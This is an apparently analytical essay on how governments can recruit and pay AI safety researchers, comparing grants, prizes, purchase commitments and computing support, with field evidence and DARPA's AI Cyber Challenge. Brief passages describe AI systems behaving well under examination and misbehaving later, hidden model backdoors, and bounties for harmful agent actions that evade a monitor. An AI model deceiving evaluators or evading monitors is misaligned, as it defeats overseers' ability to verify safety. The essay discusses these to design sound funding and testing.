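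The higher wage attracted more capable applicants. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation, so Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that higher pay had deterred people committed to public service. When the government later offered jobs, 58 percent accepted at the higher wage and 43 percent at the lower.

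The exam also tested integrity, its closest measure to the fear about unchecked work, and there was no clear difference between the two groups. But test answers are weak evidence of how people behave when nobody is watching. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such experiments, notes that the study did not examine how well people performed once hired.

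Ashraf and colleagues did measure performance, in Zambia, where the government created a new post of community health assistant in 2010. They randomly divided 48 districts between two recruitment posters. One emphasised serving the community, and the other a career in the health service, with the chance of becoming a nurse or clinical officer. Neither poster mentioned pay, which was the same for everyone. The recruits trained together for a year and all learned about the career prospects, so later differences in their work should reflect the kind of people each poster had attracted.

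Among the 1,585 candidates interviewed, those from the career districts had better exam results and seemed slightly less devoted to their communities, though the difference in devotion could easily be due to chance. Selection panels mostly chose able candidates. The recruits in both groups scored 2.55 on the study's scale of devotion to the community, and the career recruits still had better exam results. If the panels had chosen at random, the career recruits would typically have scored lower on devotion, at 2.46 against 2.54 for the other group.

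Over 18 months, the career recruits made 29 percent more household visits. In a survey of families, the share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower in the areas they served than in the other areas, where it was 21 percent. The career recruits also didn't leave sooner during those 18 months. By 2019, only five of the original 307 health assistants had applied for higher professional training.

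An experiment in Uganda gave the opposite result. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women as part-time health promoters, who visit households to give advice and sell soap, medicines and other goods for a small profit. Their earnings vary so much that very different advertisements could all be truthful. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) randomly varied the leaflets that 4,863 potential applicants received. One version advertised earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), another up to 30,000, and the third at least 7,000 (about $2).

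J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the highest advertised earnings figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest, but women who had volunteered in health care before were less likely to apply when they saw it. Recruits who had seen the lowest figure did more of the check-ups for mothers before and after birth, a central part of the job. After two years, recruits who had seen the highest figure were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit.

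A separate test with 6,845 other women helps explain why. About 40 percent of the comparison group thought the job put making money ahead of helping the community, and the share was 6.9 percentage points higher among those who saw the highest figure. Deserranno concludes that the pay acted as a signal about an unfamiliar job, and that it put off the women who most wanted to help.

### Why the results differ

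The Ugandan leaflets left the nature of the job unclear, and the job was in fact partly commercial. In Mexico and Zambia, the government was plainly recruiting for public service, so better terms could do less to change how people saw the job. The amounts also differed far more in Uganda, where the top figure was almost 29 times the bottom one, than in Mexico, where the higher wage was a third above the lower one.

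How applicants were selected also mattered. Zambia had more than seven applicants for every post, and its panels could compare exam results. BRAC's recruiting officer usually had only two or three women to choose from, so a change in who applied was much more likely to change who got the job.

Disappointment may explain some of the quitting in Uganda. Ashraf and colleagues describe the women who left as having received a "negative surprise" about their earnings, and the leaflet had advertised "up to" 200,000 shillings. If BRAC's recruits left partly because the leaflet raised false hopes, a funder should avoid advertising its largest possible grant as if it were typical.

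None of these people resembles a machine-learning engineer with a $2 million package. Just over half of the Zambians qualified for the health job had no paid work, and only 14 percent of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied. An AI funder can therefore learn little from the sizes of the effects. The reasons for the effects are more useful, and Ashraf and colleagues name three conditions under which they would expect a similar result elsewhere.

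People must know that the work benefits society, which a safety programme can ensure by explaining its purpose well. The public job must also reward ability less than outside jobs do. AI meets this condition better than rural Zambia did, because companies offer the best researchers so much. The remaining condition is that selectors can recognise ability, which is harder in AI safety. A Zambian panel could look up exam marks, and a health ministry can count household visits, but reviewers of safety research often struggle to tell good work from work that only makes models stronger.

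The biologists in Stern's study, who took lower wages in return for more freedom to do science, are much more like AI researchers. Their choice suggests that a programme with low pay has to offer something else researchers value. A government programme that pays modestly, delays publication and requires monthly reports asks researchers to accept lower pay without the freedom that made it worthwhile for the biologists.

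### What AI researchers say about company jobs

AI researchers who left or refused company jobs in 2026 have given reasons that pay doesn't address. The Chinese commentary *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers defecting from their own companies?") (不懂经, 2026) describes New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some feared losing control of the technology or objected to military work. Others thought research on unemployment and social change was better done outside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, left Anthropic after four months because he had become frightened of the models it was about to train.

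In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes resigning after failing to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises engineers never to work at a frontier laboratory, because its main output is research that makes AI more powerful before anyone knows how to control it. People who think like this are drawn to a public job partly because it isn't a company job, and their mission value may be very high.

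Academics have a further reason to stay at universities. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Chandar (2026) warn that AI expertise is becoming concentrated in a few companies as professors and students leave, and that society may lose the knowledge it needs to govern what those companies build. They acknowledge that academics give up advantages by staying. Company researchers use models that are months ahead of the public ones, and AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day of human labour. Some academics might therefore value better access to models more than a higher salary.

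These accounts come from people who chose to explain their decisions publicly, and they don't show how many others stayed where they were. A sharp response on Glenn Lockwood's website to *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a proposal for government-run AI, denies that "more affordable mission-driven staff" exist in AI. That is too strong, since AISI employs people who gave up packages worth millions, but it is a fair warning to any programme whose budget assumes that hundreds more will do the same.

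Someone who takes a company job may still care about safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a charitable funder of safety research to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Reviewers who counted company experience against applicants would turn away some committed people and many of those who know most about the newest systems.

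Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, disagrees with Carlsmith and urges safety-minded researchers to leave. Bengio founded LawZero, which needs such researchers, and so has an interest in the advice. For a funder, the most useful part of the letter is Bengio's admission that, for years, wanting to continue beloved research made it easy to dismiss warnings about its dangers. Love of research is also an intrinsic motive, and it can lead someone to neglect safety even when money plays no part. A funder looking for commitment should therefore ask whether applicants are committed to safety or only to research.

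### Setting pay and testing commitment separately

The evidence supports paying close to what good applicants could earn elsewhere, but not more. Low pay is a poor test of commitment because it excludes people for having good alternatives. If pay is very high, though, able applicants sacrifice nothing by joining, so their interest says little about their commitment. A practical compromise is to match company salaries but not company shares, much as METR does. People with valuable shares would still give up a lot, so a programme that badly needs them may have to offer more and rely more on other tests of commitment.

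According to 不懂经, companies may also let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they sign an agreement not to criticise the company. A funder that wants former employees to publish unwelcome findings should ask about such agreements before it sets the reward.

Advertisements should state realistic pay and describe the public purpose just as clearly, so that applicants don't have to infer one from the other. BRAC responded to the Ugandan results by playing down the money and presenting the role as voluntary work. That would be a mistake for a programme recruiting people who could earn several hundred thousand pounds elsewhere, because it would bring back the problem of losing able applicants.

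Questionnaires test commitment poorly when money depends on the answers. The Mexican applicants didn't know whether their answers would count, but AI researchers competing for £1 million would assume that they did and would know which ones sounded best. Past conduct is harder to fake. In Uganda, earlier volunteering distinguished the women whom high pay put off. For AI researchers, the equivalent might be publishing evidence against their own method, delaying a release because of a safety problem, or working on safety before it paid well. Reviewers should score past conduct separately from technical ability, and remember that junior researchers have had fewer chances to show commitment.

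Even good selectors will miss much of what affects performance. In Zambia, the traits that Ashraf and colleagues measured explained only 44 percent of the performance gap between the two groups. A funder should therefore hold back part of the reward until an outside assessor has verified the safety results, even if it pays for ordinary progress in stages.

Suppose a team could save g by skipping a safety check, and the assessor has a chance q of noticing. If the funder holds back an amount H, and the team loses all of it when caught, skipping the check doesn't pay as long as

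H > g/q

If a check costs £50,000 and the chance of detection is one in four, H must be more than £200,000. If better testing raises the chance to one in two, H only needs to be more than £100,000. If there is no chance of detection, no value of H is large enough, and the funder can rely only on the team's commitment.

Holding money back has a cost, because honest teams can fail too. A team that expects an 80 percent chance of passing will value a deferred £200,000 at no more than £160,000, so the funder must add at least £40,000 elsewhere to keep the offer equally attractive. The funder can reduce this cost by paying for any properly verified result, including proof that the method doesn't work, which also removes a reason to hide negative results.

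Some evidence suggests that monitoring and payment can work together without destroying motivation. In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues tested three ways to improve the work of government advisers to farmers in Sierra Leone. Community monitoring and financial incentives both helped, with limited crowding out of motivation, but changes to recruitment did not. Advising farmers is easier to observe than alignment research, so the result applies best to projects whose safety claims an outsider can test.

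## Choosing between grants, prizes and promises to buy

A funder can pay a team everything at the start, pay nothing until the team succeeds, or combine the two by holding back part of the money until an assessor has checked the results. Teams care about these terms as much as about the amount, because a team that has to wait for its money needs savings, and one that may get nothing needs the chance of a much larger sum.

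Governments can choose from five main forms of payment. A *grant* supports a project that the team has largely designed. A *research contract* pays for work that the funder has specified, often by reimbursing costs. An *inducement prize* is a sum promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. An *advance market commitment* is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it to specification. With an *equity stake*, the government buys shares in a company and takes part of the gain if the company does well.

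| Form | Who bears the risk of failure | When money arrives | What the funder must specify | Who can afford to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder | Before or during the work | A topic and a way to choose between proposals | Almost any eligible team |
| Research contract | The funder, if it reimburses costs | As the team spends | The work and the costs it will cover | Organisations with good accounts |
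| Inducement prize | The team | After success | The goal and the test | Teams with savings or backers |
| Advance market commitment | The developer, until the product passes | As buyers receive the product | Performance, price and quantity | Companies that can finance development and production |
| Equity stake | The government and the other shareholders | At the start | The share price and shareholders' rights | Companies willing to sell shares |

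A team that receives a grant may do little once it has the money. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, point out that the US National Institutes of Health doesn't withhold funds when a project fails to deliver. Researchers still have a reason to work hard, because their next grant depends on what they did with the last one. This incentive is weaker for engineers who plan to do one public project and then return to industry, so a safety programme that recruits them has more need to tie payments to results.

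A government can also buy shares in a company, so that taxpayers can recover some of the money if the company succeeds. Suppose it pays £5 million for a fifth of a start-up that has a 10 percent chance of being worth £100 million and is otherwise worthless. The stake is worth £2 million on average, so the other £3 million is a subsidy. Owning shares means the government gains from the company's sales, which is a conflict of interest if it also has to judge whether the company's product is safe. Governments can't fund universities and charities this way, because they have no shares to sell.

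### What the funder knows

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts according to what the sponsor knows and what only the inventors know. If officials can judge what a solution would be worth, they can offer a prize and let inventors work out how to win it. If they understand the work and its cost, they can write a contract. If only the inventors know what is worth attempting, a patent tends to be better, because the government doesn't have to value the idea in advance and an inventor who chooses badly earns nothing.

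Patents are a poor fit for safety research for a different reason. A patent's value depends on what customers will pay, and many of the people whom safety research protects are not customers. A patent owner who charged for a method of detecting deception in AI models would also slow its adoption.

In the framework of *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011), a prize works best when the buyer can describe what it needs but doesn't know which technology will provide it, and when developers want a guaranteed minimum payment before they invest. The buyer should cover more of the research cost in advance when the research is riskier.

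The sponsor also has to settle the terms early. Brennan and colleagues quote Wright's condition that the sponsor fix the award before it learns what the inventor knows. Otherwise a government could wait until the invention existed and then offer little more than the cost of making copies, and inventors who expected this would not start.

Tax credits, which reduce the tax of companies that do research, require the least from officials. In *Beyond the Patents-Prizes Debate*, Hemel and Ouellette (2013) think tax credits may be best when innovators know more than the government about their projects and struggle to raise money, and that grants may be best when the government is good at judging projects. But a credit for "safety research" would be easy to abuse because developers can readily describe capability work as safety work.

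### How large a prize must be

Under a grant, a team gives up its alternative only if it wins, so the reward has to exceed O − M + c/p. With a prize, the team does the work before it knows the result. Win or lose, it gives up its opportunity cost O, pays the entry cost c and enjoys the mission value M. It receives the reward R only if it wins, which happens with probability p. On average it gains when

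pR + M − O − c > 0

and so the prize must satisfy

R > (O − M + c)/p

Take the three researchers who could earn £1.2 million elsewhere, value the mission at £300,000 and spend £20,000 on applying or entering. If their chance of winning is 25 percent, the two forms compare as follows:

Grant: £1.2 million − £0.3 million + £20,000/0.25 = £0.98 million

Prize: (£1.2 million − £0.3 million + £20,000)/0.25 = £3.68 million

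The prize is nearly four times as large as the grant but costs the funder slightly less per team. If four equal teams enter and one wins, the funder gets a year's work from all four for £3.68 million, or £0.92 million each. The grant pays for one team's year at £0.98 million, and the extra £60,000 is the cost of three rejected applications. Ouellette (2014) gives a simpler version in *Innovation Law Beyond IP*, where a $1 grant is equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of a $10 prize for innovators who care only about the average return. Whether four attempts are worth more than one depends on whether the teams try different things.

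Harder goals need much larger prizes. If there is a one in five chance that any of the four teams will succeed, each team's chance is 5 percent and the prize has to be £18.4 million. The funder's average payout is still £3.68 million, because there is a four in five chance that it will pay nothing, but it must convince people that it has the full £18.4 million to pay.

Ouellette also explains why the equivalence does not hold in practice. Prize money is late and uncertain, and people may respond more to money today. A team that discounts future money by 10 percent a year and waits two years for its prize needs £4.45 million instead of £3.68 million. It must also recover its research costs, which a grant would have paid. If those are £700,000, the prize it needs rises to £6.48 million even without the delay.

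Fear of losing can matter more than either. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount to their well-being, so that losing half hurts as much as doubling pleases. For a team with savings W, that assumption gives a minimum prize of

R = (W − c) × [((W + O − M)/(W − c))^(1/p) − 1]

If the three researchers have £1.5 million in savings between them, they need a prize of £8.75 million. If they have £3 million, they need £5.76 million. The same caution about risk adds only about £1,000 to the grant they would accept, because an applicant who loses keeps the other job.

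Some teams can't enter, however large the prize, because they can't go a year without pay. An investor could fund them, but one who puts up £1 million, sees a 25 percent chance of winning and wants an average return of 30 percent will demand £5.2 million of the prize. On its own, a large prize for AI safety would therefore favour people with rich employers, including the frontier developers.

The cheapest remedy is to pay part of the money in advance. With an advance of A for each team, the condition becomes

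R > (O − M + c − A)/p

If teams don't mind risk, advances don't change the funder's total cost, because giving £500,000 to each of four teams costs £2 million and reduces the prize by £2 million. For the cautious team with savings of £1.5 million, the prize falls from £8.75 million to £2.29 million, and the funder's total cost falls from £8.75 million to £4.29 million. But the funder has to choose who receives an advance, or people will enter just to collect it, and choosing brings back some of the judging that a prize was supposed to avoid.

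| Arrangement | Payment to the winner | Advances to four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | £0.98 million | None |
| Prize | £3.68 million | None |
| Prize, two years late | £4.45 million | None |
| Prize, team pays £700,000 of research costs | £6.48 million | None |
| Prize, cautious team | £8.75 million | None |
| Prize with advances, cautious team | £2.29 million | £2 million |

People sometimes enter contests that fail this arithmetic. Brennan and colleagues report that competitors for the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a reusable crewed craft that could reach the edge of space, spent a total of about $100 million. Unless they misjudged their chances, they must have valued publicity, future business or the challenge itself at a combined $90 million or more. This is encouraging for sponsors, but an alignment prize would probably attract less publicity because the research is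 less spectacular than a rocket launch.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used both advances and prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA first paid seven small businesses $1 million each so they could afford to compete. After the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) announced $2 million for each of the top seven teams. Prizes in the final a year later were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* by ARPA-H, the health research agency that joined as a partner. The advances and prizes total $29.5 million.

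*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the contest based on its records and the finalists' code, counts 42 entrants, while CyberScoop gives 90 teams. Excluding the small-business awards, the prizes averaged about $536,000 per entrant on the lower count and $250,000 on the higher one. Neither amount would pay a team of engineers for two years. Much of the attraction must have come from the advances, the finalists' $2 million and the prestige of winning.

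Each finalist also received computing power worth $85,000 and $50,000 of credits for using language models. The seven teams spent only $359,000 of the $945,000 available to them for computing and models in the final. Participants also got credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, worth over $1 million from each company, according to Axios.

In the final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Organisers had planted flaws in real programs, many modelled on past flaws. A system earned points for an input that made a program fail, more points for a repair that kept the program working, and a bonus or penalty depending on whether it matched the two correctly. Slow answers earned less, and a system that was often wrong lost part of its score. That deduction moved Theori, one of the finalists, from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million.

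DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and repaired 43 (61 percent), taking 45 minutes on average. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws, perhaps because they leave out five projects that didn't affect the scores. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs. DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, which covers computing and models but not the engineers' pay or the prizes.

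The test measured reliability as well as skill at finding flaws. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to how reliably their systems kept running. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably knocked out two strong competitors. This outcome might suit a government that wanted dependable tools, but one that wanted new ideas could have rewarded the wrong team.

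DARPA caught some mistakes because it ran the contest in stages. In the semifinal, a system earned credit for a repair only if it had also produced an input that triggered the flaw, so systems that were good at repairs but poor at finding flaws were at a disadvantage. In the final, organisers tested each repair against every team's inputs. They also held three unscored practice rounds.

Finalists had to release their systems as open source, and *ATLANTIS (2025)*, a paper on the winning entry, reports that they were then to receive help with commercial use. Four systems were already available when DARPA announced the winners, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). The number of software maintainers who run these tools and accept their repairs would be a better measure of success than availability.

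The duty to publish was unusually strict. Of 21 prizes whose terms Brennan and colleagues list, 14 let winners keep their intellectual property if they granted a licence, and only four made them hand it over. Strict terms can keep away the people furthest ahead. Davis and Davis (2004), in *How Effective are Prizes as Incentives to Innovation?*, write that after their first flights in 1903, the Wright brothers stayed out of the many aviation contests for five years because they feared that rivals would copy them. They pursued patents instead, and in 1909 signed a $25,000 contract with the US army. An AI developer with a secret method may also stay out of a prize that requires publication.

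### A promise to buy vaccines

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to create a market for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Companies had expected little profit from a version suited to poor countries. They also had reason to fear that once they had paid for development and factories, buyers would refuse to pay more than the cost of production.

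The pledge dealt with both worries. A company that promised to supply the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose received a share of the $1.5 billion as an extra payment on its early doses. Expected need was 200 million doses a year, and a company's share depended on how much of that it agreed to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, entered in 2019, and prices fell towards $2.

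*Prizes vs Patents*, an online review summarising a 2020 study by the economists Kremer, Levin and Snyder, reports that the programme reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries caught up with the global vaccination rate about five years faster than they did for the rotavirus vaccine, also given to children, which had no such commitment.

That comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differed in other ways, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the pledge. Critics also point out that the vaccines were already in late development. The programme is therefore good evidence that a promise to buy can get factories built and prices down, but poor evidence that it can produce an invention, which is what alignment mostly still needs.

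### Paying costs in wartime

During the Second World War, the US government recruited the country's leading laboratories without offering prizes or profits. In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to create a committee for defence research, which a year later became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Until then, the government had done much of its military research in its own laboratories. Bush's office left most scientists at their universities and companies, and signed contracts with those employers.

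The office designed the contracts so that contractors would neither profit nor lose money. It reimbursed wages, materials and equipment, and added an allowance for overheads such as buildings and administration, typically 50 percent of wages at universities and 100 percent at companies. Many contractors could also keep the patents on their inventions if they gave the government a free licence. A university could therefore take on work far larger than its budget without risking its finances, and a company didn't have to hand its inventions to a rival.

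During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development spent roughly half a billion dollars through more than 2,000 contracts. MIT received the most, over $100 million. Its Radiation Laboratory opened in late 1940 to develop radar, grew to nearly 4,000 staff, and designed much of the radar that American forces used. Nobody could have set the terms of a prize for all this work in 1940, because the military's needs changed as the war went on. Contracts let officials and scientists revise the work together.

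Cost recovery worked so well partly because the war had changed the other terms in the participation condition. Mission value was enormous, and the alternatives had shrunk as students left for the forces and civilian projects lost staff and materials. AI companies in 2026, however, have very profitable alternatives. For the three researchers, "no loss" would mean paying for their research and matching the £1.2 million they could earn elsewhere, unless they were willing to accept less as their contribution to the mission. Reimbursement also gives a contractor little reason to save money, so the funder needs staff who can tell whether an expense is necessary.

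Maurer and Scotchmer describe how federally funded research shifted over time from work inside government to a system based largely on grants. They argue that no way of paying for research is best in general, and that comparing the options makes sense only within a particular setting.

### Why alignment is hard to buy with a prize

Brennan and colleagues note that a prize needs what *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (Kalil, 2006), a proposal for wider government use of prizes, calls "victory conditions". In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers knew where they had planted the flaws and could rerun each program to see whether it still crashed. Alignment has no equivalent yet, because an unsafe system could pass any test that people can now write. It might behave perfectly while people were examining it, then misbehave when it had the chance.

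Offering a prize makes an imperfect test less reliable. Suppose 100 systems enter, of which 10 are safe, and the test passes every safe system but rejects 95 percent of the unsafe ones. About 14 or 15 systems pass, and nearly a third of those are unsafe. Now let each team adjust its system and try again, up to 20 attempts in all. If an unsafe system has an independent 5 percent chance of passing on each attempt, 64 percent of the unsafe systems eventually pass, and they make up 85 percent of the winners. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because teams will pass unsafe systems just by keeping whatever changes improve their results.

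The Institute for Progress has proposed prizes for interpretability. Its *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) argues that researchers don't agree on which methods will work, so the government should avoid betting on one. It suggests separate prizes for parts of the problem, such as finding the circuits inside a model that carry out a task, and advance commitments to buy tools that meet set criteria.

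A prize works well when researchers disagree about methods but agree on what would count as success. Interpretability researchers disagree about both. An explanation of a model's reasoning can look convincing and still leave out the part that matters. An interpretability prize would be more workable if it rewarded correct predictions, such as which inputs will make a model fail, because judges can check those by running the model.

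A sponsor may also avoid paying. Gallini and Scotchmer raise this concern about vaccine prizes, where sponsors can easily find reasons to withhold the money. They also warn that paying too early could discourage better vaccines. An honest official who suspected that a winning AI system had only learned to pass the test would likewise have to choose between breaking the promise to pay and rewarding a system that had failed.

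### Narrower goals that a funder can specify

Some parts of AI safety have physical or mathematical tests. IFP proposes a prize for a method of checking an exported AI chip's location by timing its replies to a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can't be more than about 150 kilometres away. A judge could move chips and see whether the method detects it, then invite other teams to try to fool the method.

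The Institute for Progress also suggests a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that protect advanced chips from a skilled attacker without slowing the chips much. The rules would have to set a maximum loss of speed, such as 3 percent, and specify how long attackers get and what equipment they can use.

Another candidate is *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The think tank cites seL4, an operating system core that took five years to verify. It recommends funding for data sets, research and trial projects, but part of this work would suit a prize because a computer can check a finished proof. The weak point is the specification, because a proof that software never exceeds its permissions doesn't help if somebody has written the permissions badly.

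The Institute for Progress also wants prizes for reliable open-source models with proof that they contain no *back doors*, hidden instructions that change a model's behaviour when someone supplies a trigger. Such proof is probably too hard to produce at present. A funder could instead hide back doors in a set of models and pay the teams that find the most, much as DARPA did with software flaws. This would show that the winners can find that kind of back door, which is useful but much weaker than proof that a model has none.

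A funder can also pay people to find flaws in safety tools. It could publish a monitor for AI agents and offer a reward for any harmful action that gets past it, since judges can check each claim by replaying the action. If nobody claims the reward, the monitor might be good, or the reward might be too small. Brennan and colleagues regard an unclaimed prize as informative for the second reason, because the sponsor learns that the amount was not enough.

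When the government wants thousands of copies of a product, a promise to buy is better than a prize. A company that spends F on development, has a chance p of meeting the specification and can make each unit for k will need a price P, on a guaranteed order of Q units, such that

P > k + F/(pQ)

A company might spend £20 million developing a chip enclosure that costs £3,000 to make, with a one in two chance of success. If the government promises to buy 10,000, it must offer more than £7,000 each for the company to expect a profit. The company earns nothing from an enclosure that works only in the laboratory. The drawback is that the government has to guess, years ahead, how many enclosures it will want and for which chips.

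Sometimes the funder wants an idea first and then someone to carry it out. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) studies how to combine a cash prize with a contract to implement the project. In its model, the innovator should have an advantage in competing for the contract if the idea is valuable enough, and a handicap if it isn't. A team that invents an excellent AI monitor could therefore expect to build it for the government, while a team with a modest idea would face tougher competition from other builders.

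So far, governments have used prizes more for problems related to alignment than for alignment itself. The AI Cyber Challenge made its final awards in August 2025, and the £15 million British prize announced in October 2026 is for AI that helps with public policy problems. The Alignment Project and AI Forge fund research projects in advance. The think tank's 2025 proposals for interpretability prizes and purchase commitments were unfunded.

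### Matching the payment to the goal

Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that when several teams could do the work and their efficiency is unknown, the best arrangement usually combines fixed payments with prizes. The table lists that combination where attempts are expensive, and the simplest suitable form of funding otherwise.

| Features of the goal | Form of payment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
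| An open question with no agreed test, as in most alignment research | Grant | Further funding depends on what the team did with the first grant |
| An urgent task that may change, and a few laboratories clearly able to do it | Research contract that reimburses costs | Expert staff supervise the work, and pay matches what people give up |
| A reliable test, many possible methods and cheap attempts | Inducement prize | The funder sets the money aside and publishes the rules first |
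| A reliable test, but expensive attempts or teams without savings | Advances to selected teams, then a prize | Practice rounds expose faults in the test |
| A measurable product that the government wants in large numbers | Advance market commitment | A binding contract fixes the price and quantity |
| A safety product with paying customers, made by a company short of capital | Equity stake | The officials who hold the shares don't assess the product |
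| A test that an unsafe system might pass | Grants, plus small rewards for breaking the test | Nobody treats a pass as proof of safety |

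## Offering computing power and expert staff

Whichever form of payment a government chooses, it can provide part of the support in kind, such as time on a public supercomputer or advice from its own researchers. This help can be worth more to a team than it costs the government. A government that rents thousands of chips will probably pay less per chip than a university that rents eight. Some kinds of help aren't for sale, such as access to a model that its developer hasn't released, or regular meetings with someone who has tested it.

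In-kind support can also be worth much less to a team than it costs the funder. Computing credits may expire before the team has written the software it needs to use them, or may work only with a cloud company whose systems the team doesn't know. A team that needs more researchers can't use credits to pay their salaries.

### What credits are worth to a team

The safest rule is to value support at what the team would have paid for it, not at its list price. Suppose a government offers £500,000 of cloud credits and a team can use only £300,000 of them before they expire. If the team would have bought all of that computing anyway, the offer is worth £300,000. If it would have bought only £100,000 at full price and paid half price for the other £200,000, the offer is worth £200,000.

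The difference can decide whether a team applies. The three researchers in the earlier example needed a reward of about £1.17 million, but a £1.5 million grant left them only £800,000 after £700,000 in research costs. The credits, listed at £500,000, replace at most £300,000 of their spending. That raises their reward to at most £1.1 million, so they stay where they are. A funder that counts the credits at list price will expect a reward of £1.3 million and think the offer is enough. If the grant agreement doesn't let the researchers move the savings into salaries, the credits add nothing to their pay.

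The unused £200,000 in credits costs the government nothing if the cloud company donated them or charges only for computing that the team uses. If the government paid the full price in advance, it would have done better to give the team £300,000 in cash. Even expert teams leave allowances unspent. The seven teams in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge spent only 38 percent of their budget for computing and models.

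When the Alignment Project began, it offered up to £5 million of Amazon Web Services cloud credits on top of its grants, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The full amount would average about £83,000 each across 60 projects, but the AI Security Institute promised in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* to tailor each winner's package to the project's length, its technical needs and the reasons for the amount requested. A mathematician could take cash for an assistant, while a team training models could take credits. This should reduce waste, although applicants have little reason to ask for less computing than they might need when it is free.

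### Public computers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and small companies free time on public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The government measures awards in GPU hours (one chip used for one hour). The table combines Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* with the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) and its *Cloud access call* (2026), and converts the hours into the number of chips a team could run continuously.

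| Route | Who could apply | Computing offered | Chips running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months | About 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | Up to 20,000 GPU hours over three months | About 9 |
| AI Open Access (closed in July 2026) | UK researchers and AI developers | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours over 6 or 12 months | About 6 to 160 for a year |
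| Cloud pilot (closed in July 2026) | Small and medium-sized UK businesses | Up to £400,000 of credits with a commercial cloud company | Depends on the company's prices |

The smaller awards are quick to get. In its guide *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI, Britain's main research funding agency, promises access within two weeks of an application to the Rapid Access route. Nine chips are enough to test a monitor on a small model, but not to train anything close to a frontier system.

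Safety teams could apply for the larger awards, but AI safety wasn't one of the call's six priorities, which were fusion energy, materials, medical research, quantum technology, engineering biology and AI for scientific discovery. A safety team would probably have had to apply under the last of these, which includes new algorithms, and compete with people using AI to discover drugs. Projects must also take place in Britain, so most foreign winners of Alignment Project grants can't use the machines.

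The awards include no cash, and the government can pause a project when it needs the computer for urgent national work. Companies must also pay part of the cost. For a small company doing industrial research, computing can make up at most 70 percent of the project's budget, so a start-up that receives £700,000 of computing has to find £300,000 elsewhere. This rule doesn't apply to universities.

When a government gives a team time on a public computer, it may be taking that time from somebody else who would have used it. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups applied for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. Isambard-AI could supply only about 48 million in a year, even if every chip ran without a break. Applicants probably asked for more than they would have bought, but there is clearly no large stock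 of idle time. A government that wants safety research on its machines may have to reserve time for it. Five percent of Isambard-AI would be about 2.4 million GPU hours a year, enough for 24 projects of 100,000 hours each.

The American equivalent is the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and offers researchers and students computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation is setting up an operations centre to widen access, as Kelley (2026) reports in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. UC San Diego and UT Austin will run the centre jointly, according to Jamison (2026) in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*.

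In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to give the resource a permanent basis in law. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, wants to help researchers develop "safe and trustworthy AI" and fears that advanced research will otherwise happen only inside large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Safety teams fit that purpose more easily than they fit the British priorities.

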